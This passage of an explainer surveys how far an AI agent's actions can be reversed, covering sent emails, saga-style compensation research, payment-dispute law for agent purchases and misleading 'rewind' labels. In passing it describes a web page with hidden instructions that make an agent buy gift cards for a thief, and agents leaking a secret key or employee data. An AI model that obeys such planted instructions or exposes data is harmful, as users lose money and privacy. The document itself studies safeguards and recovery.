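Macs running macOS 15 or later have a safer shell command for such jobs. The `trash` command moves files and folders to the user's trash folder (Apple, *TRASH(8)*, 2023). A user could tell an agent to run `trash` instead of `rm`, although the agent might not always comply. A harness could enforce this by blocking `rm`, but scripts could still delete files. A setting that restricts only the agent's own delete-file tool would not stop `rm` or deletions inside scripts.

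## Sent messages and calls to outside services

Deleting a message from the Sent folder removes the sender's copy but not the recipient's. Once one of the web shop's 40 emails has arrived, the customer's mail provider stores it, and the customer may read it, forward it or act on it. Calls to another company's service are similar. If the agent books a courier, the courier's system stores the booking, assigns a driver and perhaps texts the customer a delivery time. The shop can cancel only if the courier allows it, and probably only before the driver collects the parcel.

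### Undo send, recall and delete for everyone

Gmail's "Undo send" works by holding the message for 5 to 30 seconds after the user clicks Send, depending on the user's settings. Clicking Undo during that time cancels delivery. This is exact restoration, since no outsider has received anything. After the delay, Gmail passes the message to the recipient's mail server and can no longer cancel it.

Gmail's send delay helps less when an agent sends the mail. The delay is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so a message sent through the API probably leaves immediately. Even with a 30-second delay, someone would have to be watching to cancel a message in time. If an agent sends 40 emails, one every two seconds, the first 25 will have left by the time it sends the last.

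Recall features act after delivery, so they work only if the recipient's system allows the message to be removed. Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient have accounts in the same organization, so it can't recall the shop's messages to customers. The older version of recall also failed if the recipient had already opened the message. The newer version can remove opened messages, but the recipient still knows what they said.

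"Delete for everyone" in chat apps has similar limits. WhatsApp allows it for about two days and leaves a notice that the sender deleted a message. Recipients may have read the message by then, or seen it in a notification. Apple's Messages lets users unsend a message for two minutes, but a recipient whose device runs old enough software keeps it. Judging only from how these features work, people who use them could easily come to think they can take back a sent message for a while, and expect the same when an agent sends it.

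### How a saga offsets finished steps

*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) gives two options for handling an effect outside a system's control. The system can withhold the effect until it has safely stored the state that led to it, or compensate for the effect afterwards. Undo send withholds the message. The standard method of compensation is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987 for database jobs that run too long to keep a single transaction open.

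A saga divides a long job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and commits each one as it finishes. Each step $T_i$ has a planned offsetting step, $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system runs the offsetting steps for everything already finished, starting with the latest:

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \dots,\; T_{j-1},\; C_{j-1},\; \dots,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The sequence has no $C_j$ because, in a saga, a failed step is assumed to have changed nothing.

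Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to book a trip to a trade fair. The agent books a flight for \$420 ($T_1$) and a hotel for \$300 ($T_2$). The airline's system automatically emails the itinerary to the owner and to a supplier whom the owner plans to meet, because the agent listed both as contacts. The agent then tries to rent a car ($T_3$), but none are available. The saga cancels the hotel, which keeps a \$45 fee, and then the flight, which is fully refundable:

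| After this step | Owner has paid | Active bookings | What other people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | \$0 | None | Nothing |
| $T_1$, book flight | \$420 | Flight | Supplier has the itinerary |
| $T_2$, book hotel | \$720 | Flight, hotel | Hotel expects a guest |
| $T_3$, rent car, fails | \$720 | Flight, hotel | No change |
| $C_2$, cancel hotel | \$465 | Flight | Hotel has a cancelled booking on record |
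| $C_1$, cancel flight | \$45 | None | Supplier still expects the owner |

Every offsetting step worked, so the saga would count as a success. But the owner has still lost \$45, and the supplier may have turned down another meeting. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) calls this phantom compensation, in which a system compensates for an effect but an outside consequence of that effect remains. The saga has no step for telling the supplier because the airline, not the agent, sent that email.

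*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes successful compensation as a return to the original state. *Four conditions* is more accurate here because it says only that compensation reaches one of a broader class of states that count as the same as the original. The first and last rows of the table are the same if the only question is which bookings the owner holds, but they differ on the owner's bank statement and in the supplier's diary.

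Assuming that a failed step changed nothing is also risky with outside services. If the car company's reply had timed out, the company might still have reserved a car, as with the lost payment confirmation in *UndoBench*, and the saga would not have canceled the reservation.

Some effects have no adequate offsetting step. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) proposes using collateral posted in advance to reimburse people for losses that remain after recovery. It excludes public leaks because nobody can credibly estimate their cost beforehand. If the agent had attached the shop's customer list to one of its emails, a refund or correction would not make the list private again.

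### Research systems that compensate or hold back effects

SagaLLM applies sagas to groups of agents that plan a task together. It records which steps depend on which, so that after a failure it can work out what to offset and in what order. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the offsetting steps and supply their inputs, which the model can get wrong. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call and looks up pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". It asks a model to find the pair only if the tool's developer has not supplied one. RAC also retries the failed step and looks for an alternative before cancelling anything. In the trade-fair example, it might have found a train and kept the other bookings.

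If RAC finds no offsetting action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification that may need more work. The assumption is wrong for email, since a tool for sending email may have no offsetting action because nothing can unsend a message. A rollback could then finish without an error while the emails remain in 40 inboxes.

Systems can avoid this by withholding messages. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, let an agent make reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but hold its emails in a queue. The agent receives a reply saying that the email is queued. Atomix sends it if the whole group of actions succeeds and discards it otherwise. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 tasks that failed, 100 in each of five ways, so that the email should never have gone out:

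| Method | Emails sent that should not have been, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |
| Restore a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a matching set of tasks that succeeded, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix did not reach zero unwanted emails by blocking everything. Two other methods also let no unwanted emails out, but developers had to write more code for each tool. The wrongly classified case shows that this protection depends heavily on someone correctly labeling email as irreversible in advance.

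A queue can also leave a task half done. If Atomix releases two emails and the second repeatedly fails, the first has already been sent. Atomix records that it was sent but cannot recall it.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds outgoing actions in an outbox, but it checks the whole task before releasing any of them. In the main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key. The team built 45 tasks that each broke a rule in a similar way. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Existing kinds of safeguards blocked 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon blocked all 45.

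These results show that holding effects back works when the system can recognize the failure in time. But in the web-shop run, the agent misread a price list and, at the user's request, sent well-formed emails to the right customers. Cordon might well have released those emails, because it checks where information came from and whether the agent has permission to use it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave judging whether an action makes sense to a separate check that developers can add. A person reading the queued emails would probably be the best protection against this mistake. Queues also don't suit messages that the agent needs answered before it can continue, such as a question to a hotel.

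*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how recoverable each action is before it happens and blocks the action if the score is too low. An action with an exact inverse scores $w$, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the labeler's confidence. If compensation leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, the score is $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$. An irreversible action or an external side effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. With full confidence and a loss of 0.15 for the hotel fee, cancelling the trade-fair bookings would score 0.85, above the threshold of 0.80. Adding an email to the supplier would reduce the score to 0.

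This caution can lower task scores. POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and for the strongest model on airline tasks, it lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.54. Kang and colleagues note that task scores do not directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

The rollback dialog in *Task-State Governance* (2026) previews which completed steps it would restore and marks those it cannot compensate for automatically. It is meant to prevent "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility." So at least some designers think users will overestimate rollback, although a design choice doesn't measure what users believe.

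### What is available outside research

Hapuarachchi, who also worked on RAC, reviewed 38 harnesses and runtimes and found none that compensates for an agent's external effects. Langflow and Letta came closest, but they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Three of the 12 research prototypes had tested compensation, but only on benchmarks. Harnesses instead ask for approval beforehand or confine the agent to a sandbox. A user of an ordinary agent product who wants to correct an email the agent has sent therefore has to write the correction or ask the agent to write one.

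*Always-On Agents* counts 27 of 435 works as having any rollback mechanism. That count includes restoring an agent's own memory and compensating for a half-finished workflow, so the number that address a committed payment or message must be smaller. The survey's labels are also uncertain. A second person independently coded 236 of the works, and of the 19 that at least one coder marked as having rollback, both coders marked only 11.

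The 435 works are mostly research papers, including benchmarks, surveys and older work on human memory, so the 94% figure is better evidence of what researchers study than of how many agents lack rollback. By the same coding, 269 works deal with retrieving stored information, about ten times as many as deal with rollback.

### How people judge an agent's repairs

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which responses people prefer after an agent has caused harm. They used a language model to write 775 scenarios of such harm and propose repair plans for each. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The researchers derived eight qualities of a plan from these explanations, including its speed, its focus on the core problem and how thoroughly it addressed all the harm.

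Another 230 people then compared 1,130 pairs of plans. They rated each plan on the eight qualities and chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. Three qualities had a clear relationship with their choices:

| Quality | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing a plan, per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.258 | Up 29% |
| Focus | 0.249 | Up 28% |
| Comprehensiveness | −0.319 | Down 27% |

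Each figure holds the other seven ratings constant. People tended to prefer the less comprehensive of two plans that they rated equally fast, focused and likely to work, which does not necessarily mean they disliked thorough repairs. Good communication had no clear effect overall, though it mattered more in some settings, such as mental health support, and less in scenarios about social media.

Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and they often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value, but hurried or inconsistent ratings could also produce a kappa this low.

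The researchers also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to repair harm on a simulated desktop. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two versions that wrote ten plans and selected one. One version used a small model trained on the 1,130 comparisons to select the plan, and the other used a larger model following the list of eight qualities. Thirty people watched pairs of videos and chose the better repair. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the version with the trained model to Claude alone 67% of the time, and the version with the list 61% of the time.

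In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide Slack channel instead of a private one for accountants. It deleted the message, checked that only the accounting team still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned about the error. This is a good repair, but in a real company, colleagues might have read or copied the spreadsheet before the agent deleted the message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovery can only reduce some harms, not reverse them.

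The study measured which repairs people preferred, but not whether they thought a repair had undone the harm or what they would have expected an undo button to do. One rater compared two agents that had each sent a message asking people to disregard an earlier one. The rater chose the agent that sent it after 13 seconds over the one that took 19, following the instruction to prefer the faster agent when outcomes were the same. We can't tell from that choice whether the rater thought either message would make the recipients forget the first one.

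## Payments and purchases made by an agent

In the web-shop run, the agent charged a customer's card, and the shop could refund the charge because it had received the money. When an agent spends its user's own money, someone else then holds it, so the user gets it back only if the seller agrees or if the law or the payment network's rules require a refund.

### Four ways to get money back

Cancelling an order stops the purchase before the seller fulfills it. If the seller has only reserved the money on a card, the reservation lapses and the seller never collects the money, which puts the buyer almost exactly back where they started. A refund is a new payment from the seller to the buyer. Sellers mostly set their own refund terms, and some keep a fee.

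In a card dispute, the buyer asks the bank that issued the card to reverse a charge. If the bank agrees, it credits the buyer and takes the money back from the seller through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. This is called a chargeback, and the seller can contest it. Error correction does not depend on the seller. If a bank sends the wrong amount, or a thief makes a transfer from a customer's account, US law requires the bank to correct the account even when it cannot recover the money.

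All four have different grounds, though a buyer may think of each as "getting a refund". When an agent makes a mistake, the most important question is usually whether the user authorized the payment.

### Authorized and unauthorized payments

Two US regulations govern most consumer payments. Regulation E covers debit cards, bank debits and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official comments on both.

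The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. Examples include a payment with a stolen debit card and a payment by a scammer who tricked the consumer into revealing a password. But if the scammer persuades the consumer to send the money, the transfer does not meet the definition, because the consumer made it.

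According to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker a card and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. Suppose a man gives his sister his debit card to buy \$40 of groceries, and she also buys a \$400 jacket. As far as the bank is concerned, he has to pay for the jacket, and he remains liable until he tells the bank that she may no longer use the card. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains almost the same rule for credit cards.

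The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says it is "largely settled" between users and their banks that someone who hands payment credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the consequences, with narrow exceptions. Under that reading, a wrong purchase by an agent the user gave credentials to is an authorized payment.

Others are less sure. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group for retail banks, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, but calls it "at best, unclear" how the credit card rule applies. The regulations refer to a "person" who has authority, and the CFPB's examples are people. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, raises the same question about Regulation E and warns that banks could have to cover agents' errors. Still,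 a bank could argue that the company running the agent is the person the user gave the card to, so users would be unwise to count on the exception.

Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not end the user's liability. Under both regulations, the user has to notify the bank or card issuer, and notifying them protects the user only against later payments.

A malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that make an agent buy gift cards for a thief. The CFPB's comments on credit cards treat a transaction as unauthorized if someone initiated it through fraud, even without obtaining the card. The matching comment on debit cards and transfers mentions only people who obtained the card or login through fraud. A credit card user therefore seems to have the stronger argument that the purchase was unauthorized, but the Consumer Bankers Association lists compromised agents among the unresolved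 legal questions.

### Reversing each type of payment

The table shows the main US rules for consumers. All the payment types except cryptocurrency also have legal protection against unauthorized payments.

| Payment type | Who can return the money | Other grounds for a claim against the bank or card issuer | Time to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Seller or card issuer | Buyer did not accept the goods or services, or the seller did not deliver them as agreed; accounting errors | 60 days from the first statement showing the charge |
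| Debit card | Seller or bank | Bank errors; under network rules, also problems such as undelivered goods | 60 days from the statement for bank errors; networks set their own limits |
| Bank debit | Seller or bank | Bank errors, such as a wrong amount | 60 days from the statement |
| Instant transfer | Recipient, by a new payment, or the sender's bank | Bank errors, such as a wrong amount | 60 days from the statement |
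| Cryptocurrency | Usually only the recipient | None that a buyer can count on | No general right to claim |

Credit cards offer the broadest protection. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* lists late deliveries, wrong quantities and wrong items as examples of delivery that is not "as agreed". It excludes complaints about the quality of goods the buyer has accepted. The buyer must send the card issuer a written notice but does not have to contact the seller first. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. Until then, the buyer need not pay the disputed amount, and the issuer must not report it as overdue.

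A credit cardholder can also withhold payment over a dispute that the seller has failed to resolve. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the seller, and the purchase must normally be over \$50 and made in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase took place. The cardholder can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase, and only if they would have a claim against the seller.

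*Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) lists what counts as an error for debit cards and transfers. It is an error if a bank sends \$6,000 when the consumer ordered a \$600 transfer, but probably not if an agent entered \$6,000 by mistake and the bank sent that amount. The list does not include wrong or undelivered goods. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, however, the card networks go beyond what the law requires by adding their own chargeback rights for problems such as undelivered goods.

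The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take 45 days, or 90 for point-of-sale debit card purchases, if it provisionally credits the account. If the consumer says a transfer was unauthorized, the bank has to prove otherwise. Even when the claim succeeds, the consumer may bear part of the loss. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits that share to \$50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and \$500 if they take longer. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement can be liable without limit for later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented. For credit cards, the limit is \$50.

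A person who orders the wrong item with their own debit card has no claim under Regulation E, because choosing badly is not on its list of errors. Buying through an agent adds a new way to make that mistake. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) therefore overstates the difference when it argues that Regulation E would deny people who buy through agents the dispute rights they have for every other electronic transaction.

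Instant transfers are widely known to be final, and they are final between banks. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) describes payments on the two US services, FedNow and RTP, as irrevocable. But the bank must follow the same refund rules as for any other unauthorized transfer if a thief sends an instant transfer from a consumer's account and the consumer reports it in time. The bank bears the loss if it cannot get the money back. A consumer who believes that money sent by instant transfer can never be recovered therefore underestimates what can be reversed.

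The UK also protects some payments that the customer did authorize. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, if they claim within 13 months. The rules exclude ordinary disputes with a genuine seller, so they would not cover a purchase in which an agent picked the wrong product from a real shop. It is less clear whether they would cover a payment to a fake shop that deceived only the agent, because they were written for fraud that deceives a person.

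A confirmed cryptocurrency payment normally can't be recovered unless the recipient sends it back. Some technology companies are building ways for agents to pay outside the card networks, partly to avoid the fees sellers pay on card purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for a lower price may choose these methods, and that federal protections may not apply to some or all of them. The agent's choice of payment method can therefore affect how much protection the user has. A CFPB proposal (2025) addressed how Regulation E might extend to new payment mechanisms, but a year later the association still described the question as open.

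Businesses have fewer of these rights. Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the web shop's account does not qualify. According to Goodwin, state law governs a business's payment orders and generally binds the business to a payment, even one nobody authorized, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

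### The wrong \$600 flight

Suppose a traveler in New York gives an agent a personal credit card and asks it to book a flight to London on "10/11", meaning 10 November. On 1 September the agent buys a non-refundable \$600 ticket for 11 October. The traveler notices the mistake on 5 September.

If the traveler had noticed the same day, they could probably have canceled for free. For bookings made with them at least a week before departure, US airlines generally have to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours. A "non-refundable" purchase can therefore be less final at first than it sounds. By 5 September that period is over, and the airline's terms determine whether the traveler gets anything back, such as credit towards another flight.

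The traveler could tell the card issuer that the purchase was unauthorized. Under Goodwin's reading, this claim would probably fail because the traveler gave the agent the card and asked it to buy a flight. The agent may not even have exceeded its instructions, since "10/11" can mean either date. Goodwin expects many disputes over details that the user left out. In its example, an agent books a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket meets every stated requirement, but the user could argue that enough time to make the connection was an implied requirement.

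The traveler could also claim that the airline did not deliver the flight as agreed. This claim is weak too, because the airline sold a seat on an 11 October flight and is ready to provide it. It would be much stronger if the agent had ordered a ticket for 10 November and the airline had issued one for 11 October. If the statement showing the charge goes out on 20 September, the issuer must receive the written notice by 19 November. The traveler can withhold the \$600 while the issuer investigates.

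If the agent had instead paid by instant transfer, the \$600 would have left the traveler's account within seconds. The bank would have sent the right amount to the right recipient, so it would have no error to correct. The airline could still return the money in a new payment, and its cancellation terms might be the same.

| What went wrong | Credit card | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent booked the wrong date; traveler notices within 24 hours | Probably a free cancellation | Probably a free cancellation |
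| Agent booked the wrong date; traveler notices later | Probably loses the \$600, but can withhold it during a dispute | Probably loses the \$600 |
| Airline took the money but never issued a ticket | Card issuer should credit the \$600 | Traveler has to pursue the airline |
| Thief made the payment with stolen details | Loses at most \$50 | Bank has to refund most or all of it after a prompt report |

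The payment method matters most when the airline fails to provide a ticket. When the agent makes the mistake, the traveler probably loses the \$600 with either payment method, although the credit card gives them more time and more grounds to dispute the charge. Someone who has won a chargeback against a dishonest seller could easily expect the same protection when their own agent makes a mistake.

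### Rules from card networks

Card networks can promise more protection than the law requires, and all the major US networks have zero-liability policies. These policies cover unauthorized payments, so by themselves they do not help a user whose agent made a mistaken but authorized payment.

According to Goodwin, Visa's rules require companies whose agents make purchases to register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. In a dispute, a record showing that the user asked for 10 November would help the traveler, while one showing only "10/11" would help the airline. Following Visa's rules does not protect the company from a claim by its own customer. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, and Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that both networks are working with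 the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Identifying an agent helps guard against impostors but does not establish what its user wanted.

American Express appears to have gone further. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that in 2026 the company committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. If so, the traveler might recover the \$600, provided they used an American Express card and a registered agent. This account is secondhand, though, and the outcome would depend on whether American Express counts a purchase based on an ambiguous date as erroneous.

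If a card network returns the money, somebody else usually pays. Goodwin expects sellers to bear most losses from successful credit card disputes, even when they did nothing wrong. Sellers with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing the ability to accept cards. Large sellers may be able to pass the cost to the agent's provider by contract, but small shops are less likely to have that leverage.

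Goodwin's lawyers also suggest showing users the refund terms and asking for consent before each purchase. They say this would reduce risk but concede that it would make the product less attractive, since people use shopping agents partly to avoid such checks.

### What regulators have not settled

Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, reports that as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, EU or UK was written specifically for purchases by agents. The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would be the first. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in March that it was considering whether agent payments need new or different regulation, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). In the US, the Center for Data Innovation has asked the CFPB to update Regulation E. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes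 Congressman Bill Foster, who worries about whether there is enough legal certainty when agents get payments wrong.

The least settled question is what the agent's provider owes the user. Goodwin says this depends in each case on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper adds that an AI agent might not owe its user the duties a human agent would, and that product liability law may or may not apply. An arbitration clause could also keep a claim against a provider or seller out of court. The purchase itself may well be binding, because most US states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract without anyone reviewing the terms.

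PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one official's opinion, and users can't rely on it today. The report also warns that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires. This resembles the PocketOS case, in which a token for managing web domains could also delete a database.

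### What consumers expect

Lawyers and banks predict that consumers will expect their money back. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* suggests that a user may call an agent's overpriced purchase "unauthorized" while the bank and seller consider it valid. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) predicts that people will seek returns or chargebacks when an agent books the wrong hotel or a flight at a bad time, and the Consumer Bankers Association expects many to ask their bank for compensation. These are informed guesses, made partly by organizations whose clients or members would bear the costs. They also concern what people will do rather than what they believe. A traveler might dispute a \$600 charge because it takes little effort, without expecting to win.

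Visa processed more than 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% from 2019, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Growth in card use could account for some of the increase. Many people evidently know that they can dispute a charge, but the total does not show how many won or whether they understood the grounds for a dispute.

Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money. Some may doubt that they could get it back, but others may distrust an agent's taste or not want to share their card details. A survey on whether people expect to recover their money would have to ask separately about theft, undelivered goods and an agent's mistake, because a person could be right about the first two and wrong about the third.

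Even someone who has disputed a debit card payment could be wrong about the outcome. During a long investigation, the bank provisionally credits the account and must let the customer spend the money. If it later finds no error, it can take the money back, so a customer who read only the message about the credit might remember the dispute as a success.

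## What labels such as rewind and restore suggest to users

Users of AI agents may have seen no description of an undo feature other than the word on its button, such as "Rewind" or "Restore". These words mean different things in different products.

### One word with several scopes

Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a rewind feature in the Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for developers building their own agents. The feature restores the data that ADK manages for one session, but not data saved for the user across sessions or for the whole app. Developers have to restore outside systems themselves. Suppose a courier firm's agent saves the wrong address to a customer's permanent profile and books a van. After a rewind, the exchange is gone from the model's context, but the wrong address and the booking remain.

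According to LangChain, the company that develops the LangGraph framework, LangGraph's "time travel" feature resumes a workflow from an earlier checkpoint, with or without changes to the saved state. Steps before the checkpoint do not run again, but later steps do, including requests to outside services. In the web-shop run, this could email the 40 customers again. If the developer had put an approval pause before the emails, LangGraph would pause there again, so a person could stop the second batch.

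Other vendors use broader phrases. Obvious, whose agent works on documents and spreadsheets, tells users that after a restore "Everything rewinds to that moment." *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes its research system as an "undo" button for an agent's memory.

| Wording | Product | Documented scope |
|---|---|---|
| "Rewind" | Claude Code | Files changed with its edit tools, the conversation, or both; not most changes by shell commands |
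| "Rewind" | Google's ADK | One session's data; not data shared across sessions, or outside systems |
| `/rewind` | Kiro's terminal version | A new conversation from an earlier turn; no files |
| "Restore", described as a "safety net" | Kiro's desktop editor | Files changed with built-in edit tools, and the conversation; not changes by shell commands or outside tools |
| "Time travel" | LangGraph | Saved workflow state; later steps run again |
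| "Everything rewinds to that moment" | Obvious | Documents, sheets and files in the project |
| "You never have to worry about losing your work" | Replit | Project files and the conversation, plus the development database if the user selects it; not the production database |
| "Undo" button | ChronoMem | The agent's long-term memory; not effects on outside services |

A user who learned the word "rewind" from one product could expect another product's version to reverse more or less than it does. They might wrongly expect Kiro's `/rewind` to restore files, or they might use the one in GitHub Copilot's terminal just to try a different prompt, and so lose their own edits.

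Replit also compares its checkpoints to save points in a video game. Loading a saved game restores the entire game world because all of it is inside the program. The comparison works fairly well for an app that nobody else uses yet, but it is misleading for a live shop, where a rollback doesn't reverse customers' orders or card charges.

### How a name could cause an overestimate

The argument that such labels lead users to overestimate undo has three premises:

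1. Users infer what a feature can reverse from its name.
2. The name does not mention any limit.
3. The limits are in documentation that few users read.

These premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because a user who sees "rewind" with no stated limit could assume that it affects only the chat. The argument also has to assume that users give the label a broad scope, for example by believing that a rewind reverses everything the agent did.

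The labels "rewind", "restore" and "time travel" don't specify what they act on, but some labels do. Claude Code's menu has separate options for restoring code and restoring the conversation, and Anthropic titles its developer guide "Rewind file changes with checkpointing". Kiro's desktop editor uses the name "Fork conversation" for what its terminal version calls `/rewind`. Naming the object helps, but users can still miss important limits. For example, deleting a price list is a file change, but Claude Code does not track deletions made by shell command, and a user could not learn this from the phrase "file changes".

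The third premise is only partly true, because some limits appear where people use the feature. Claude Code warns users when a restore has skipped files it was tracking. Replit's rollback screen offers "Database" as an additional option, which suggests that a rollback does not include the database automatically. However, the option covers only the development database, and a user who selects it could reasonably think that it also covers live customer data.

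The first premise is about what users believe, so product documentation cannot settle it. Research on private browsing is better evidence, and it is also relevant to whether reading the documentation would help.

### The precedent of private browsing

Private browsing, like a rewind, changes only what is on the user's own device. After a user closes a private window, the browser keeps no history or cookies from it. But the websites, the user's employer and the internet provider may still have records of the visit, much as a rewind leaves emails in the inboxes of the web shop's customers.

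*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 460 people in the United States about an imaginary browser called Onyx. Each participant read one of 13 explanations of its private mode. Twelve came from real browsers, and the other was a deliberately vague control saying the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations. The overall scores covered only the 14 situations where the right answer did not depend on the browser or the context.

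Nearly everyone was right about some effects of private browsing that they could see on their own computer. 97.2% knew that downloaded files would remain, and 94.8% knew that the history menu would not list the pages visited. They did worse on records that other people hold. More than half (56.3%) wrongly thought that their searches in private mode would not be saved while they were logged in to a Google account. Similarly, 37.0% wrongly thought that an employer could not track private browsing on its own network, and 22.0% thought the same of their internet provider. If people reason about undo in the same way, they will be more accurate about files on their own computer than about changes on remote systems.

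Some participants reasoned from the feature's name. One wrote that a website collecting their IP address "would defeat the purpose of privacy". But the survey called the feature "private browsing mode" for every participant, so the study did not isolate the name's effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that browser makers consider renaming the feature, but they did not test a new name.

For *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2020), Abu-Salma and Livshits asked 25 people in London more directly about the term, in interviews of about 90 minutes each. Only five described the browser feature when asked what "private browsing" meant. Others mentioned encrypted connections, anonymity or logging in securely, and one described browsing without getting a virus. Some participants had similar beliefs about the feature itself. One used it in a coffee shop to encrypt their data,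 which private browsing does not do. This supports the first premise, although interviews can't show whether the word caused the belief or people picked up both from somewhere else.

### Whether explanations correct the mistake

Wu and colleagues told all participants to read the explanation they were given and let them reopen it during the survey. Even so, only two of the 12 real explanations, both from desktop Chrome, produced significantly better scores than the vague control. Their readers averaged 11.1 and 11.3 correct answers out of 14, compared with 10.4 for the control. Users can read a vendor's explanation and still overestimate the feature, so the third premise may matter less than it seems to.

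Users are much less likely to hold a particular misconception about a feature if its explanation addresses it. Firefox's desktop and mobile explanations of private mode both advertised "tracking protection", but only the desktop one added that an employer or internet provider could still see which pages a person visits. Of those who read the desktop version, 5.9% thought private mode would stop their internet provider from tracking them, compared with 37.1% of those who read the mobile version. For tracking by employers, the figures were 17.1% and 45.7%. A vendor that wants users to know that a rewind won't bring back files deleted by shell commands should probably say so next to the button.

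An explicit exception can also mislead people. Firefox's desktop text about private browsing said that the browser would save downloads. It does save the files, but most private modes do not keep them in the browser's list of downloads. Of the people who read this text, 77.1% wrongly expected the list to include them, compared with 32.4% of the control group. Similarly, a warning that rewind ignores shell commands might lead Claude Code users to give up on a file that rewind can restore because an edit tool had modified it earlier.

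More thorough teaching worked better. Abu-Salma and Livshits gave participants a seven-question quiz, and 21 of the 25 overestimated what private mode does. After a 15-minute tutorial, the average score rose from 3.21 to 6.31. Participants retook the quiz in the same interview, so the result does not show how long they remembered the answers. Few people would also complete a 15-minute tutorial on an undo button.

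### What does not carry over to undo

The percentages from private browsing shouldn't be used as estimates for undo. "Private" names a goal that many protections could serve, while "rewind" names an action. People also know from experience that they can't take back most emails, so few may expect a rewind to do it. They seem more likely to overestimate what a rewind can recover when it comes to deleted files and database rows, which are closer to the things it does restore.

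Users can also discover the limits of undo more easily than those of private browsing. A person may never find out that their internet provider recorded a visit, but anyone who looks for a missing price list will notice that it is gone. Even so, a quick test can give false confidence. One of Wu and colleagues' participants checked whether Google would suggest a search she had made in private mode, and when it did not, she concluded that Google had no record of it. Similarly, a user who sees rewind restore an edited file could wrongly conclude that it would restore a deleted one.

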